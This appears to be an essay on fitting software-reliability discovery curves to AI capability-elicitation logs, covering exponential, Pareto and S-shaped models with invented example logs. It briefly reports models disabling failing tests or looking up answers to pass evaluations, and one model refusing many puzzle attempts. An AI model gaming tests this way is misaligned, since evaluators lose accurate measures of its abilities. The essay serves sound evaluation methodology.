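# Concave and S-shaped discovery curves for AI elicitation data

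## Discovery curves and the records that elicitation produces

A discovery curve plots the cumulative number of discoveries against search effort. Software engineers have fitted such curves to test records since the 1970s, mainly to estimate how many faults remain in a program. The method could in principle also help people who evaluate AI models, since they spend weeks trying to find out what a model can do and must eventually decide when they have looked hard enough.

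Two families of curve can be fitted to an elicitation record. On a concave curve, discoveries come fastest at the start and slow from then on, while on an S-shaped curve they start slowly, speed up, and then slow down. The two can imply very different things about what remains to be discovered, even when they are fitted to the same record.

### Elicitation, and why a score is a lower bound

After a model is trained, evaluators use capability elicitation to bring out the most it can do. A language model that fails a task when simply asked may solve it with better instructions, a command line, more attempts, or further training on similar tasks. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, describes its approach in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, published in July 2025. Its techniques include prompting the model to break a task into parts,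 providing tools such as a Python interpreter, generating several answers and keeping the best, and using agent scaffolds, which are programs that let a model act, look at the result and act again. The protocol cites research in which elicitation improved performance about as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training computation.

A test score is a lower bound on what a model can do. A success shows that the model can do the task under at least one setup, but a model that fails under every setup tried so far may still succeed under another.

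In a research update published in October 2025, the AI Security Institute reported running nine models on 71 cybersecurity puzzles, with ten attempts per puzzle, and reviewing the 6,390 transcripts. One model had refused to engage in at least 30% of its attempts, mostly by typing refusals into the tool meant for submitting answers. Its pass rate was an accurate record of what happened, but the institute could not say whether the model could solve the puzzles it had never tried.

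The lower bound holds only if the successes are real. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (July 2026), guidance for outside evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, warns that elicitation can also push estimates too high. Models sometimes pass by finding the answer online or by disabling a failing test. Evaluators who tune their prompts on the same items they use for the final score will also overfit to those items. To prevent this, the guidance recommends using a handful of items for exploration and roughly 70–80% of the rest for tuning, and leaving the other 20–30% unseen until tuning is over. It is safest to call a result a lower bound when it concerns particular tasks with verified solutions, and less safe when it is a percentage that is supposed to generalise.

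A score also does not show how far it falls below the true capability. The AI Security Institute points out that pass rates alone do not show whether more engineering would get more tasks solved, or how much each extra unit of engineering would add. The ceiling and slope of a discovery curve estimate those two quantities.

### How software testers estimate what they have not found

The idea comes from software reliability growth models, which are named for the way a program's reliability grows as testers find faults and developers repair them. *Software Reliability Growth Models* (Wood, 1996) describes testing at Tandem Computers, which made systems for businesses that needed to avoid downtime. Testers filed a report for each failure, and developers checked whether it described a new defect. Between 30% and 40% of reports were misunderstandings or rediscoveries. Wood fitted a curve to the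 cumulative number of new defects, plotted week by week against the amount of testing. To estimate how many defects remained, Wood subtracted the number already found from the level at which the curve flattened.

Nafreen and Fiondella (2021), in *Software Reliability Models with Bathtub-shaped Fault Detection*, fit curves to a typical case in which nineteen weeks of testing a program of over 1.3 million lines found 328 faults. One curve levelled off at about 349 faults, which leaves about 21 to find.

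At Tandem, the models predicted 33, 33 and 10 remaining defects for three sets of software, and 34, 28 and 9 turned up in the first year of use. These predictions were close, but Wood also reports having to modify the data or the technique for each release, so the figures do not validate any fixed procedure. The US National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015) concludes that such models are of limited use for prediction at best.

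The vocabulary carries over to elicitation with little change. Write t for the effort spent so far, whether in days, evaluator hours, runs or tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes). Then:

- m(t) is the height of the discovery curve at t, the number of findings the fitted curve predicts by that point. The actual log is a staircase that climbs around it.
- The discovery rate is the slope of the curve, in findings per unit of effort.
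- The total, a, is the level the curve approaches. Pritchard, Mitra and Nagaraju (2024), in *Three-Stage Adjusted Regression Forecasting (TSARF) for Software Defect Prediction*, define it as the expected number of unique faults that indefinite testing would discover.
- The remaining findings are the total minus what the search has found so far.
- The rate per remaining finding, h(t), is the discovery rate divided by the number of remaining findings.

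The last of these, h(t), matters most for choosing the curve's shape. A discovery rate can fall because the search has got worse or because little is left to find, and h(t) distinguishes the two cases.

Most of these models also assume that discoveries follow a non-homogeneous Poisson process. This means that discoveries arrive one at a time at random moments, and their average rate depends only on how much effort has gone in. Finding more than expected in one week does not change the chance of doing so in the next. "Non-homogeneous" means that the average rate changes over time. *Non Homogeneous Poisson Process Model based Optimal Modular Software Testing* (2009) gives the example of vehicles arriving at a traffic light.

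The assumption fixes how much scatter to expect. If the curve predicts four findings in some period, the standard deviation is two. The same scatter applies to the number of findings still to come. If four are expected, the actual number lies between one and eight about 96% of the time. This uncertainty exists even if the curve is exactly right, and any doubt about the curve's shape adds to it.

### An invented log

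Suppose a team spends six weeks eliciting one model on a fixed list of 24 tasks. The log below is invented.

| Week | Change to the setup | Tasks solved for the first time | Cumulative findings | Rate per remaining finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Plain instructions and a command line | 1 | 1 | 0.06 |
| 2 | Repair of a tool that garbled its output | 2 | 3 | 0.13 |
| 3 | Instructions to plan before acting | 4 | 7 | 0.29 |
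| 4 | Larger token budget per attempt | 3 | 10 | 0.30 |
| 5 | Ten attempts per task in place of three | 2 | 12 | 0.29 |
| 6 | A second copy of the model checks the work | 1 | 13 | 0.20 |

Each entry in the last column is the week's findings divided by the number still to be found at the start of that week. This calculation uses a total of 17, the level at which a standard S-shaped curve flattens when the team fits it to these counts.

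Between weeks 3 and 5, the discovery rate halves from four findings a week to two, while the rate per remaining finding barely changes. The search is as effective as before, but there is less left to find. In weeks 1 and 2, by contrast, nearly everything is still left to find, but the team is bad at finding it. The dip in week 6 rests on a single task, which is too little data to interpret.

The log also shows where the Poisson assumption is likely to be weak. The four findings of week 3 may all come from one change to the instructions, in which case they are not independent. Wood thought independence was a reasonable assumption for software, except in badly tested sections of code, where defects turn up in disproportionate numbers. Elicitation probably violates it more often, since one good scaffold can enable success on a group of similar tasks. Such clusters increase the real scatter,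 so error bars that rely on the Poisson assumption will be too narrow.

### Where findings differ from faults

As a working definition, a finding is one discovery in an elicitation campaign, typically a task that the model solves for the first time, with a transcript confirming that the solution is genuine. Later solutions of the same task are rediscoveries and do not count as findings.

Software reliability models usually assume that developers remove each fault at once and introduce no new ones. Recent applications such as *Evaluation of a Foundational Model and Stochastic Models* (2025), which forecasts outages of machine-learning services, still make this assumption. In elicitation, nobody repairs what is found. The model stays the same, and new findings become rarer only because fewer tasks remain unsolved. The same calculations still work as long as evaluators don't count rediscoveries,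 which Wood had already excluded to allow for late repairs.

Elicitation is easier in one respect. The National Research Council's main criticism is that corrections introduce new defects, so reliability does not improve steadily. This problem does not arise in elicitation because there are no corrections.

In elicitation, the evaluators' technique changes. The argument for a finite total in software is that a finite amount of code should contain a finite number of defects. A model's weights are finite too, but what people can get out of them depends on methods, some of which may not exist yet. The AI Security Institute lists new agent frameworks and newly discovered elicitation methods among the outside developments that can let users draw new capabilities from a model after its release. So a fitted total is best read as what this team, with this kind of technique, would eventually reach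 on this list of tasks. That is narrower than everything the model can do, and a safety decision may depend on the wider quantity.

The records also differ. Testers log faults one by one, whereas evaluators mostly report a mean accuracy or the share of tasks a model solved at least once in some number of attempts. In the October 2025 study, the newest models solved 55% of the 71 puzzles at least once, or about 39 puzzles. That count gives only the end point of a discovery curve and doesn't show the order in which the puzzles were solved.

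Averages are worse for this purpose because they combine gains and losses. A new prompt may solve five more tasks but fail two that were previously solved, so the score shows a net gain of three where a discovery log would show five findings. Scores can also fall, unlike a cumulative count of findings. For open-ended work graded against a rubric, someone has to choose a pass mark before counting findings, and a different pass mark gives a different curve.

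Evaluators who follow current guidance already collect most of the data needed to plot a discovery curve. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks them to document what they changed in each iteration, why they changed it, and how the results moved. These records don't include effort, but evaluators can often reconstruct it from the timestamps and token counts in the run logs. The AI Security Institute has its researchers report negative results as well as positive ones, which is essential for a discovery curve because a week without progress still counts as effort. Evaluators keep the final test items out of sight until tuning is over, so the log describes progress on the tuning items.

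### Two shapes and one decision

Discovery curves are useful in practice for deciding when to stop testing. For software, Goel and Okumoto, who proposed the standard concave model in 1979, based the decision on three costs: fixing a fault during testing, fixing it once the software is in use, which costs more, and running tests per unit of time. Testing is worth continuing as long as the discovery rate, multiplied by the saving from catching a fault early, exceeds the cost of testing per unit of time. An evaluator could reason the same way, replacing the cost of a late fix with the harm from a capability that surfaces only after release, though that harm is far harder to price.

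The rule of stopping when the discovery rate drops below a threshold is easy to apply to a concave curve, because the rate only falls and so stays below the threshold once it gets there. An S-shaped curve has a low rate at both ends. In the invented log, the team makes one finding in week 1 and one in week 6, so a team that stopped as soon as it made fewer than two findings a week would have stopped after week 1, with one of the eventual thirteen findings.

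The estimate of what remains depends just as heavily on the curve's shape. The standard S-shaped curve gives a total of about 17 for the invented log, which leaves four tasks to find. The standard concave curve cannot bend upwards to follow the slow start, so its best fit to the same six weeks is almost a straight line and gives a total of about 170. That total is impossible here because the list has only 24 tasks. An open-ended search has no list to check against, and with thirteen findings an ordinary goodness-of-fit test would not reject the straight line either.

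## The case for concave curves

If there is a fixed number of things to find, each discovery leaves fewer for later, so discoveries should slow down from the start, which makes the curve concave. The standard concave model, Goel and Okumoto's exponential model, formalizes this idea with the single assumption that each remaining finding has the same constant chance of turning up per unit of effort.

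### The exponential model

Write b for that chance. If the total is a, then a − m(t) findings remain after effort t, and the discovery rate is b times that number:

m′(t) = b(a − m(t))

In other words, the rate per remaining finding, h(t), is always b. The number remaining shrinks by the same proportion in every unit of effort, so it equals ae^(−bt), and the discovery curve is

m(t) = a(1 − e^(−bt))

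Suppose 20 tasks are within a model's reach and a team solves one in five of the remaining tasks each week. The team can expect four solutions in the first week, 3.2 in the second (a fifth of 16), 2.6 in the third and 2.0 in the fourth, or about 12 in four weeks. Here b is about 0.22 rather than 0.20, because the pool shrinks during the week.

If each month yields a fixed fraction of the previous month's findings, two monthly counts are enough to estimate the total. If a team makes ten findings in the first month and six in the second, the fraction is 60% and the estimated total is 10/(1 − 0.6) = 25, with nine left to find. If the second month had yielded nine, the estimated total would be 100, with 81 left. Three more findings in one month therefore make the estimated remainder nine times as large, and if the second month matches or beats the first, the calculation gives no finite total.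 For this reason, Wood insists that the discovery curve must visibly bend before anyone trusts the estimated total. In Wood's experience, the estimates did not settle until about 60% of the way through testing.

The assumption of a constant chance of discovery on each attempt can be realistic. Miller (1985), in *Exponential Order Statistic Models of Software Reliability Growth*, considers a fault that causes a failure on a small proportion of a program's possible inputs. If testers choose inputs at random, the next input has the same chance of exposing the fault however many have already missed it, so the waiting time until discovery is close to exponential. Similarly, if a language model solves a task on 2% of independent attempts and the evaluator keeps the setup fixed, the next attempt has a 2% chance of success whether ten attempts have failed or a hundred.

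It is much less plausible that every finding has the same chance. Some tasks are far harder than others.

### Why unequal difficulty cannot produce an S

One might expect a list with many hard tasks to give a slow start. It can't, as long as each task's difficulty stays fixed. Miller gives every finding its own constant rate, λᵢ, and assumes that the findings arrive independently. The chance that finding i has turned up by time t is then 1 − e^(−λᵢt). Adding up these chances gives the discovery curve, and differentiating twice gives its slope and the change in its slope:

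- m(t) = Σ(1 − e^(−λᵢt))
- m′(t) = Σ λᵢe^(−λᵢt)
- m″(t) = −Σ λᵢ²e^(−λᵢt)

Every term in the last sum is positive, so the minus sign in front makes m″ negative at every t, whatever the rates are. A hard task adds little to the discovery rate, but like an easy task, it adds the most at the start, so no mixture of easy and hard tasks can make the rate rise.

Miller calls these exponential order statistic models, because a discovery log is a set of exponential waiting times sorted from shortest to longest.

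Unequal difficulty changes how the curve slows down. With ten easy tasks, each found at a rate of 0.5 a week, and ten hard ones, each found at a rate of 0.05, the expected findings in each of the first six weeks are 4.4, 2.9, 1.9, 1.3, 0.9 and 0.7. The rate per remaining finding drops from 0.275 to 0.08 over those weeks because the easy tasks are found first and nearly everything left is hard. An exponential curve through the cumulative counts at weeks 3 and 6 levels off at about 13.5, which would leave between one and two tasks to find, but about eight remain.

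In this model h(t) can only fall or stay level. The invented log in the previous section seems to contradict this, since h(t) rose from 0.06 to 0.30 within four weeks. A defender of concave curves can reply that the log is very short, with three findings in the first two weeks and seven in the next two. If each of the ten findings had been equally likely to fall in either fortnight, the second would still have had seven or more about one time in six.

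### Completely monotone rates

The fixed-difficulty assumption rules out more than S-shaped curves. Differentiating repeatedly shows that the discovery rate is positive, its first derivative is negative, its second is positive, and the signs keep alternating. A function with this pattern is called completely monotone. The discovery rate therefore falls more and more slowly.

Miller also proves the converse. If a discovery rate is completely monotone, tends to zero, and gives a finite number of findings in any finite period, then some collection of constant individual rates (possibly random or infinite) produces it. This result can be used to check whether a proposed formula is compatible with fixed difficulties. The Weibull curve, a(1 − e^(−(bt)^c)), is compatible when the exponent c is at most 1 but not when c is larger, which is also when the curve becomes S-shaped.

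Ariela Sofer and Miller used this property to avoid picking a formula. In a 1991 paper that Miller reprints in *Statistical Modelling of Software Reliability*, they cut the record into equal intervals and compute the raw discovery rate in each. They then find the least-squares fit to these rates among sequences whose differences alternate in sign up to the third or fourth order. To forecast, they compute the highest and lowest continuations that the same constraints allow and take the midpoint.

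They tested the method on simulated records with about 40 findings each, forecasting a further period a quarter as long as the record. For one set of records from a power-law process, an exponential curve forecast 65% too few findings on average, while their method forecast 17% too many. For one set from an exponential process, a power-law curve forecast 112% too many and their method 49% too many. The formula that generated the data did best, but with real data that formula is unknown. The highest and lowest continuations were poor error bars, since they enclosed the true average in only 6% to 40% of runs.

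The method is appealing because it assumes so little about how hard the findings are. But it does assume that their difficulty does not change, so it will flatten any slow start in the record, and an evaluator therefore cannot use it to find out whether the record is S-shaped.

### Long tails and missing totals

Software faults vary widely in how hard they are to find. In experiments for NASA, Nagel and colleagues debugged the same programs many times (fifty times each in one experiment), which let them estimate each fault's failure rate separately. The rates formed a roughly geometric sequence, with each rate a fixed fraction of the one before. *A Software Reliability Model Based on a Geometric Sequence of Failure Rates* (Wagner and Fischer, 2016) reports the same pattern in Siemens projects, with a ratio between 0.92 and 0.96. At those ratios the rate halves every 8 to 17 faults, so in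 a program with a hundred faults, the rarest is thousands of times rarer than the most common at the lower ratio and dozens of times rarer at the higher one.

An exponential curve gives too low a total for such a record, because it takes the exhaustion of the common faults for the exhaustion of all of them. Two other concave models have longer tails. Littlewood's model of 1981 lets the rates vary from one finding to the next according to a gamma distribution, a flexible family of distributions for positive quantities. Averaging over those rates gives

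m(t) = a(1 − (1 + t/c)^(−k))

The constant c sets the scale and k sets the shape. People often call this the Pareto model because the waiting times follow a Pareto distribution. The rate per remaining finding is k/(c + t), so the search gets steadily less effective as effort t increases.

The Musa-Okumoto logarithmic model of 1984 has no finite total:

m(t) = A ln(1 + t/c)

Here the discovery rate, A/(c + t), approaches zero so slowly that the count never levels off. Every doubling of c + t brings the same number of new findings. Wood accepts that no program has infinitely many faults, but points out that programmers usually rewrite the code before anyone finds them all. A curve without a ceiling makes no sense for elicitation on a fixed list of tasks, though it may suit an open-ended search.

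These models fit the data about equally well but give very different estimates of the total. Each curve in the invented example below passes through eight findings at week 3 and twelve at week 6.

| Model | Week 6 | Week 12 | Week 26 | Week 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 12 | 15.0 | 16.0 | 16.0 | 16 |
| Pareto (k = 1) | 12 | 16.0 | 19.5 | 21.5 | 24 |
| Musa-Okumoto | 12 | 16.7 | 22.5 | 28.0 | none |

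The curves differ by at most a third of a finding during the first six weeks, so we couldn't distinguish them using any realistic log. Their forecasts for week 12 are also close. But the estimated number of findings remaining after week 6 is four, twelve or unlimited, depending on the curve.

More careful fitting won't remove this problem because, as Miller shows, the three models belong to a single family. A suitably scaled Pareto curve approaches the logarithmic curve as k shrinks towards zero, and the exponential curve as k and c grow together. A record of finite length has no sharp boundary between finite and infinite totals, and a logarithmic curve may fit data from a process with a finite total better than the correct model does.

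No concave model has consistently won forecast comparisons either. Wagner and Fischer tested their geometric model against four established ones on telecommunications, web and defence data. At least one other model beat theirs on every project, but their model's forecasts were never disastrously wrong, whereas one of the strongest competitors forecast about seven times the actual number of failures on a Siemens project.

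A campaign can also miss rare findings. If a finding takes, on average, as much effort to discover as the whole campaign provides, the chance of missing it is 37% (e^(−1)). Miller notes in *Making statistical inferences about software reliability* that the same model shows how difficult it is to verify very reliable software statistically, using aircraft controls as the example. Evaluators face much the same difficulty when they want to rule out a single dangerous capability.

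### What software records look like

Most of the failure records that Peter Keiller and Miller collected do not start slowly. If real records did, the theory would matter little. In another 1991 paper that Miller reprints, they divide the total running time of twenty records, each with between 17 and 288 failures, into tenths. The first tenth has the most failures in fifteen of the records and ties for the most in one. In the steepest record, 63 of 101 failures came in the first tenth. These counts would show a long slow start, but not one that lasted less than a tenth of the running time.

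The Tandem study is more useful for judging forecasts, because Wood kept tracking the software after it went into use. Tandem's quality assurance groups tested four releases for 12 to 20 weeks each. Wood counted only the two most severe classes of defect, logged the computer execution time each week, and fitted nine models, some concave and some S-shaped. To protect confidential data, Wood rescaled everything so that release 1 had exactly 100 defects in 10,000 hours. Readers therefore can't work out how much random scatter the real counts should have had.

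Wood describes all four records as concave when plotted against execution hours, the only measure of effort that gave credible forecasts. This fairly describes release 1, but release 4 is less clear, with 11 defects in the first 2,216 hours and 14 in the next 2,065, before a marked slowdown. Wood reports the full comparison of models only for release 1. For that release, the exponential model's forecast at the end of testing was the closest to the eventual count, and two variants of the model gave identical results. The exponential model's forecasts for all the releases were as follows.

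| Release | Defects found in testing | Forecast of remaining defects | Defects in first year of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 33 | 34 |
| 2 | 120 | 64 | 8 |
| 3 | 61 | 23 | 20 |
| 4 | 42 | 10 | 9 |
| 2 and 3 combined, two-stage model | 181 | 33 | 28 |

Three of the four single-release forecasts are very good, but the one for release 2 is eight times too high. This is partly because very few customers ever used release 2, so its remaining defects had little chance to appear. Release 3 was much the same software with some additions, and its testing began before release 2's had ended. Wood therefore treated the two as one release that received new code partway through.

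The two-stage repair fits one exponential curve to the discoveries before the new code arrived and another to those after it. Wood used these curves to estimate when testing would have found each defect if all the code had been there from the start, then fitted a final exponential curve to those estimated times. That curve gave a total of 214 defects, 33 more than testing had found.

Wood says the differences between releases were evident during testing, so the adjustments did not come from hindsight. But Wood also says release 2 was examined because its forecast had turned out far too high. For release 4, Wood added the test hours of other groups that were reporting many of the defects. Only releases 1 and 3 test the plain procedure, and their forecasts at the end of testing support it well. Earlier forecasts were much worse. In week 10 of release 1, the model predicted 98 defects in total,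 and the eventual count was 134.

The combined record of releases 2 and 3 also gives defenders of concave curves a way to explain an upturn. Discoveries sped up at about 9,700 hours because the new code came in and there was more to find. A new scaffold could have the same effect in elicitation by making previously impossible tasks possible. An apparent S would then be two or more concave curves joined end to end. This explanation is plausible when the log records a major change where the curve turns up. Without such a record, an analyst could explain any shape by adding a new stage wherever the curve rises.

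### What the argument assumes

The concavity proof requires every λᵢ to stay constant, so the searchers' skill must not change. Miller warns that the exponential assumption can fail when a program's inputs change non-randomly over time or depend on earlier ones. Repeated attempts with a fixed setup avoid this problem, but it can still arise when an evaluator reads earlier transcripts before writing the next prompt.

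However, some learning is compatible with a concave curve. The discovery rate is h(t) multiplied by the number of remaining findings, so it rises only if h(t) grows proportionally faster than that number falls. A team that solves a fifth of the remaining tasks each week would have to become more than a fifth more effective each week for its discovery rate to rise. If it solves only 2% of them a week, it needs to improve by just over 2% a week. Concavity is therefore a safer assumption for a search that is already going well than for one that has barely begun to succeed.

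The other assumption is that one finding does not affect the chances of another. The proof holds even if findings merely arrive in clusters, because the average count is the sum of the individual chances, although clusters can make a single log look S-shaped by accident. The proof fails when one finding makes others possible. Suppose solving one task reveals a trick that other tasks require, and each of those tasks then has the same rate as the first. If the trick opens up one further task, the expected curve for the pair still never steepens, but if it opens up two, the curve steepens at the start.

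## The case for S-shaped curves

The concavity proof assumes that searchers do not get better at searching. That assumption is least plausible at the start of a campaign, when people do not yet understand what they are testing and have just set up their tools. If the search improves quickly enough, the discovery curve is S-shaped.

Yamada, Ohba and Osaki (1983) developed this idea for software in *S-Shaped Reliability Growth Modeling for Software Error Detection*. They proposed what became known as the delayed S-shaped model and applied it to real error data. In *s-Shaped Software Reliability Growth Models and Their Applications* (1984), they discussed it alongside a second model, the inflection S-shaped model, and examined both in terms of the error detection rate per error, which is h(t).

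### Three reasons for a slow start

Testers may find little at first because they are still learning the software. *Software Testing Models Against Information Security Requirements* (2013) attributes the S shape to this initial period of study. An elicitation team would similarly need time to learn which instructions work on a new model and where its attempts tend to fail.

A slow start can also occur without any learning if each discovery takes two steps. This was the original argument for the delayed model. Yamada and Osaki (1989) explain in *ソフトウェア信頼度成長モデルに基づく最適リリース問題*, a Japanese paper on when to release software, that testers first observe a failure and then analyse its cause, and only the analysis reveals the error. In elicitation, an evaluator might notice from a transcript that an attempt failed for a reason other than the model's ability. The evaluator must then work out the reason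 and correct the setup before the model solves the task.

The remaining explanation is that some faults stay hidden behind others. Ohba (1984), in *Inflection S-Shaped Software Reliability Growth Model*, allowed for the mutual dependency of errors to make the standard assumptions more realistic. According to Khatri, Chhillar and Singh (2013), in *Improving the Testability of Object-oriented Software during Testing and Debugging Processes*, Ohba assumed that testers cannot detect some faults until they have removed others. For example, if a program crashes on its opening screen, testers cannot find the faults on later screens until the crash is fixed.

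In elicitation, the obstacles are in the setup. While a model refuses to attempt a puzzle, evaluators can't see whether its tools would fail or its token budget would run out. Overcoming the refusals exposes the tool problem, and repairing the tools exposes the budget problem. All three elicitation counterparts are analogies with software, and whether evaluators improve with practice is an empirical question.

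The literature often mixes up these mechanisms. Yamada and Osaki base the inflection model on both dependence between errors and the test team's growing familiarity with the software. Their Japanese name for it means roughly "familiarisation S-shaped". Khatri and colleagues attribute the delayed curve to improving test efficiency. *Non Homogeneous Poisson Process Model based Optimal Modular Software Testing* gives the delayed model's formula but justifies it with Ohba's argument about dependent faults. Evaluators therefore can't infer why a curve is S-shaped from the name of the model that fits it.

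### The delayed S-shaped model

Suppose testers have a constant chance b, per unit of effort, of noticing each fault they have not yet noticed. The number noticed by time t, n(t), then follows the exponential model a(1 − e^(−bt)), where a is the total number of faults.

Suppose they also have a constant chance b of isolating the cause of each fault that they have noticed but not yet explained. If a fault counts as found only once they have isolated its cause, the discovery rate is

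m′(t) = b(n(t) − m(t))

Solving this equation with no findings at the start gives the delayed S-shaped model:

m(t) = a(1 − (1 + bt)e^(−bt))

Its slope and the change in its slope are

- m′(t) = ab²te^(−bt)
- m″(t) = ab²(1 − bt)e^(−bt)

The slope is zero at the start because nobody has noticed anything to explain. It rises until t = 1/b and falls from then on. Dividing the slope by the number of remaining findings, a(1 + bt)e^(−bt), gives

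h(t) = b²t/(1 + bt)

This rises from zero towards b, and is at b/2 when the curve is steepest.

When the delayed curve is steepest, testers have explained 26% of the faults (1 − 2/e), noticed but not explained another 37%, and not yet noticed the remaining 37%. The backlog of unexplained failures is also largest then, so evaluators can test the two-step explanation if they record when they first noticed each problem. The delayed curve for the invented six-week log has a b of about 0.46 a week, so it is steepest just after week 2, when the team should have a backlog of about six tasks. If the team's notes show no such backlog, the two-step explanation is wrong for that log, even if the curve fits well.

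The two steps may differ in speed. Huang, Kuo and Lyu (2007), in *An Assessment of Testing-Effort Dependent Software Reliability Growth Models*, derive a more general curve with separate rates for detecting and isolating faults, which becomes the delayed model when the rates are equal. If effort is steady and one step is ten times as fast as the other, the slope peaks with only 15% found, whichever step is faster. So the two-step mechanism produces a pronounced S only when both steps take similar effort. Checking that a solution is genuine may take minutes when finding it took days, so the curve would be almost concave. But diagnosing a faulty setup could easily take as long as noticing that something was wrong, which would make the S more pronounced.

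Huang and colleagues also derive the same formula from a one-step search in which h(t) rises as b²t/(1 + bt). The discovery curve alone therefore can't show whether the testers were learning or working through a backlog. Huang and colleagues warn that testers may not improve much within a single development cycle, and note that the original model was for data on isolated faults. These points favour the two-step explanation for software.

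The learning explanation also requires an extreme assumption. Because h(t) starts at exactly zero, searchers would have to begin with no ability to find anything, even by luck. The delayed model is S-shaped for every positive value of b, so it cannot represent a team that starts out moderately competent.

### The inflection S-shaped model

Ohba's model allows for such a team:

m(t) = a(1 − e^(−bt))/(1 + βe^(−bt))

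When β is zero, this is the exponential model. Otherwise β determines how much worse the search is at the start than at the end. The slope and the rate per remaining finding are

- m′(t) = ab(1 + β)e^(−bt)/(1 + βe^(−bt))²
- h(t) = b/(1 + βe^(−bt))

The discovery rate per remaining finding starts at b/(1 + β) and rises towards b, so searchers end up 1 + β times as effective as they began.

The hidden-fault argument leads to the same formula. Let r be the share of faults that testers could detect at the start. Suppose that the detectable share of the remaining faults rises in a straight line from r to 1 as the number of findings goes from zero to a. The discovery rate is then

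m′(t) = b(r + (1 − r)m(t)/a)(a − m(t))

The solution is Ohba's curve with β = (1 − r)/r. Khatri and colleagues also describe a 1992 model by Kapur and Garg that has the same form but assumes a different mechanism, in which repairing one fault sometimes removes others that never caused a failure.

If β = 5, testers can detect one fault in six at the start under the hidden-fault argument, or end up six times as effective as they began under the learning argument. The slope peaks at t = (ln β)/b, about 1.6/b, when the share of faults found is (β − 1)/(2β), or 40%. As β grows, that share approaches but never reaches 50%.

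With 20 tasks and b = 0.5 per week, the expected numbers of findings in the first six weeks are 2.0, 2.5, 2.9, 3.0, 2.7 and 2.2. The slope peaks early in the fourth week, when eight tasks have been solved. The sixfold improvement has little effect on the weekly counts because fewer tasks remain each week. In a real log of this length, random scatter would be enough to hide the rise completely.

### Learning has to outrun depletion

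The exact condition for an S comes from differentiating m′(t) = h(t)(a − m(t)):

m″(t) = (h′(t) − h(t)²)(a − m(t))

The number of remaining findings is positive, so the slope of the discovery curve rises only while h′(t) exceeds h(t)². The term h′(t) is how fast the search is improving, and h(t)² represents the slowdown from having fewer findings left. This condition holds for any smooth h(t), whatever makes it change.

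In the inflection model, h′(t) divided by h(t)² is βe^(−bt). This ratio starts at β and falls steadily, reaching 1 at the turning point. If β is 1 or less, the ratio never exceeds 1 and the curve is concave throughout. In this model, searchers who become at most twice as effective therefore produce a concave curve, even though they keep learning.

Larger improvements do produce an S, but often a faint one.

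| Final effectiveness compared with the start | β | Share found when the slope peaks | Peak discovery rate compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1 | 0% | 1.0 times |
| 3 times | 2 | 25% | 1.1 times |
| 6 times | 5 | 40% | 1.8 times |
| 11 times | 10 | 45% | 3.0 times |

If a team became three times as effective, its discovery rate would rise by about an eighth before falling, which is too little to detect in a log with a few dozen findings. So a record that looks concave is weak evidence that the team didn't learn. Clear improvement alone also doesn't justify using an S-shaped curve, because the improvement may have been too small or too slow to bend the curve upwards.

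The twofold threshold depends on the inflection model's use of b to set both the pace of learning and the pace of the search. If evaluators instead repair a broken tool overnight, doubling their chance of solving each remaining task, their discovery rate doubles the next morning. The curve turns upwards even though the search has become only twice as effective. Abrupt changes like this are probably common in elicitation, and a smooth S-shaped curve describes them only roughly.

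Unequal difficulty makes an S-shaped curve less likely. Take the earlier mixture of ten easy tasks and ten hard ones, with initial rates of 0.5 and 0.05 a week, and assume that learning multiplies all the rates by the same factor. If every task had the average rate of 0.275, discoveries would speed up at the start only if the team were improving by more than 27.5% a week. With the mixture, that threshold rises to 46% a week, the sum of the squared rates divided by the sum of the rates. The threshold is higher because the easy tasks supply most of the early discoveries and also run out fastest, so the team must improve faster to offset their depletion.

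### Easy and hard findings together

A record may contain some findings that need only one step and others that need two. Osaki, Yamada and Kimura (1992) divide software errors into an easy class, which testers tend to detect early, and a hard class, which they tend to detect later. They use an exponential curve for the easy class and a delayed S-shaped curve for the hard class, and add the two together. If a share p of the findings is easy, the total curve is

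m(t) = ap(1 − e^(−b₁t)) + a(1 − p)(1 − (1 + b₂t)e^(−b₂t))

An earlier model by Yamada and Osaki also divides errors into easy and hard, but both classes follow exponential curves, so the total is always concave. The 1992 model can produce an S-shaped curve because it assumes a different kind of search for hard errors.

At the start, the change in slope is a((1 − p)b₂² − pb₁²), so the curve steepens there only if the ratio of hard to easy findings exceeds (b₁/b₂)². This requires a simple majority of hard findings when the two rates are equal, and more than four hard findings for every easy one when the hard class has half the rate of the easy class.

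Even then, the S shape can be slight. With eight easy tasks, sixteen hard ones and equal rates, the discovery rate peaks at only 21% above its starting value, when 19% of the tasks have been found.

If the hard class is much slower, the discovery rate can fall and then partly recover. Suppose the eight easy tasks have a rate of 1 a week and the sixteen hard ones have a rate of 0.1 a week for each of their two steps. The discovery rate starts at eight a week and drops to 0.54 by week 5, when the team has solved nearly all the easy tasks and between one and two of the hard ones. It then rises to 0.59 by week 10. A team looking only at its discovery rate in week 5 would probably conclude that it was nearly finished, even though more than fourteen of the 24 tasks were still unsolved.

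This pattern seems plausible for elicitation. A new model may solve many tasks once it has a command line, while other tasks need an evaluator to diagnose a failure and build a scaffold around it. The logged discoveries would rise steeply at first, as on a concave curve, and the second group would appear only after the first had nearly run out.

### How the models perform on software data

Some of the direct evidence for S-shaped curves comes from a 1988 conference paper, *Experimental evaluation of software reliability growth models*, in which Kikuno, Inoue and colleagues used data from compilers that five university students had built. The S-shaped models fitted the data better than the exponential model and gave more accurate estimates. Students building a compiler probably learn more as they go than a professional test team would, so this setting favours an S-shaped curve. But it may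 resemble an evaluator's first weeks with an unfamiliar model more closely than the work of Tandem's quality assurance groups does.

*An experimental evaluation of S-shaped software reliability growth models in academic environment* (1990) found that the delayed model also had better fit and accuracy than the inflection model on data from university student projects. This is slightly surprising because the inflection model is more flexible, but it also has an extra quantity to estimate, and a new method of estimating the inflection rate improved its results in the study. In a short log, β depends almost entirely on the first few findings, so a few lucky or unlucky days can change it a lot.

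S-shaped models fitted to the same data can give very different estimates of how much remains to be found. Khatri and colleagues fitted several models to 298 bugs in SQuirreL, an open-source database program, that users and developers had reported between October 2001 and April 2010. A two-class model with an exponential curve for simple faults and a delayed S-shaped curve for hard ones estimated that 213 bugs remained. When they added a learning term like Ohba's to the hard class, the estimate fell to 15.

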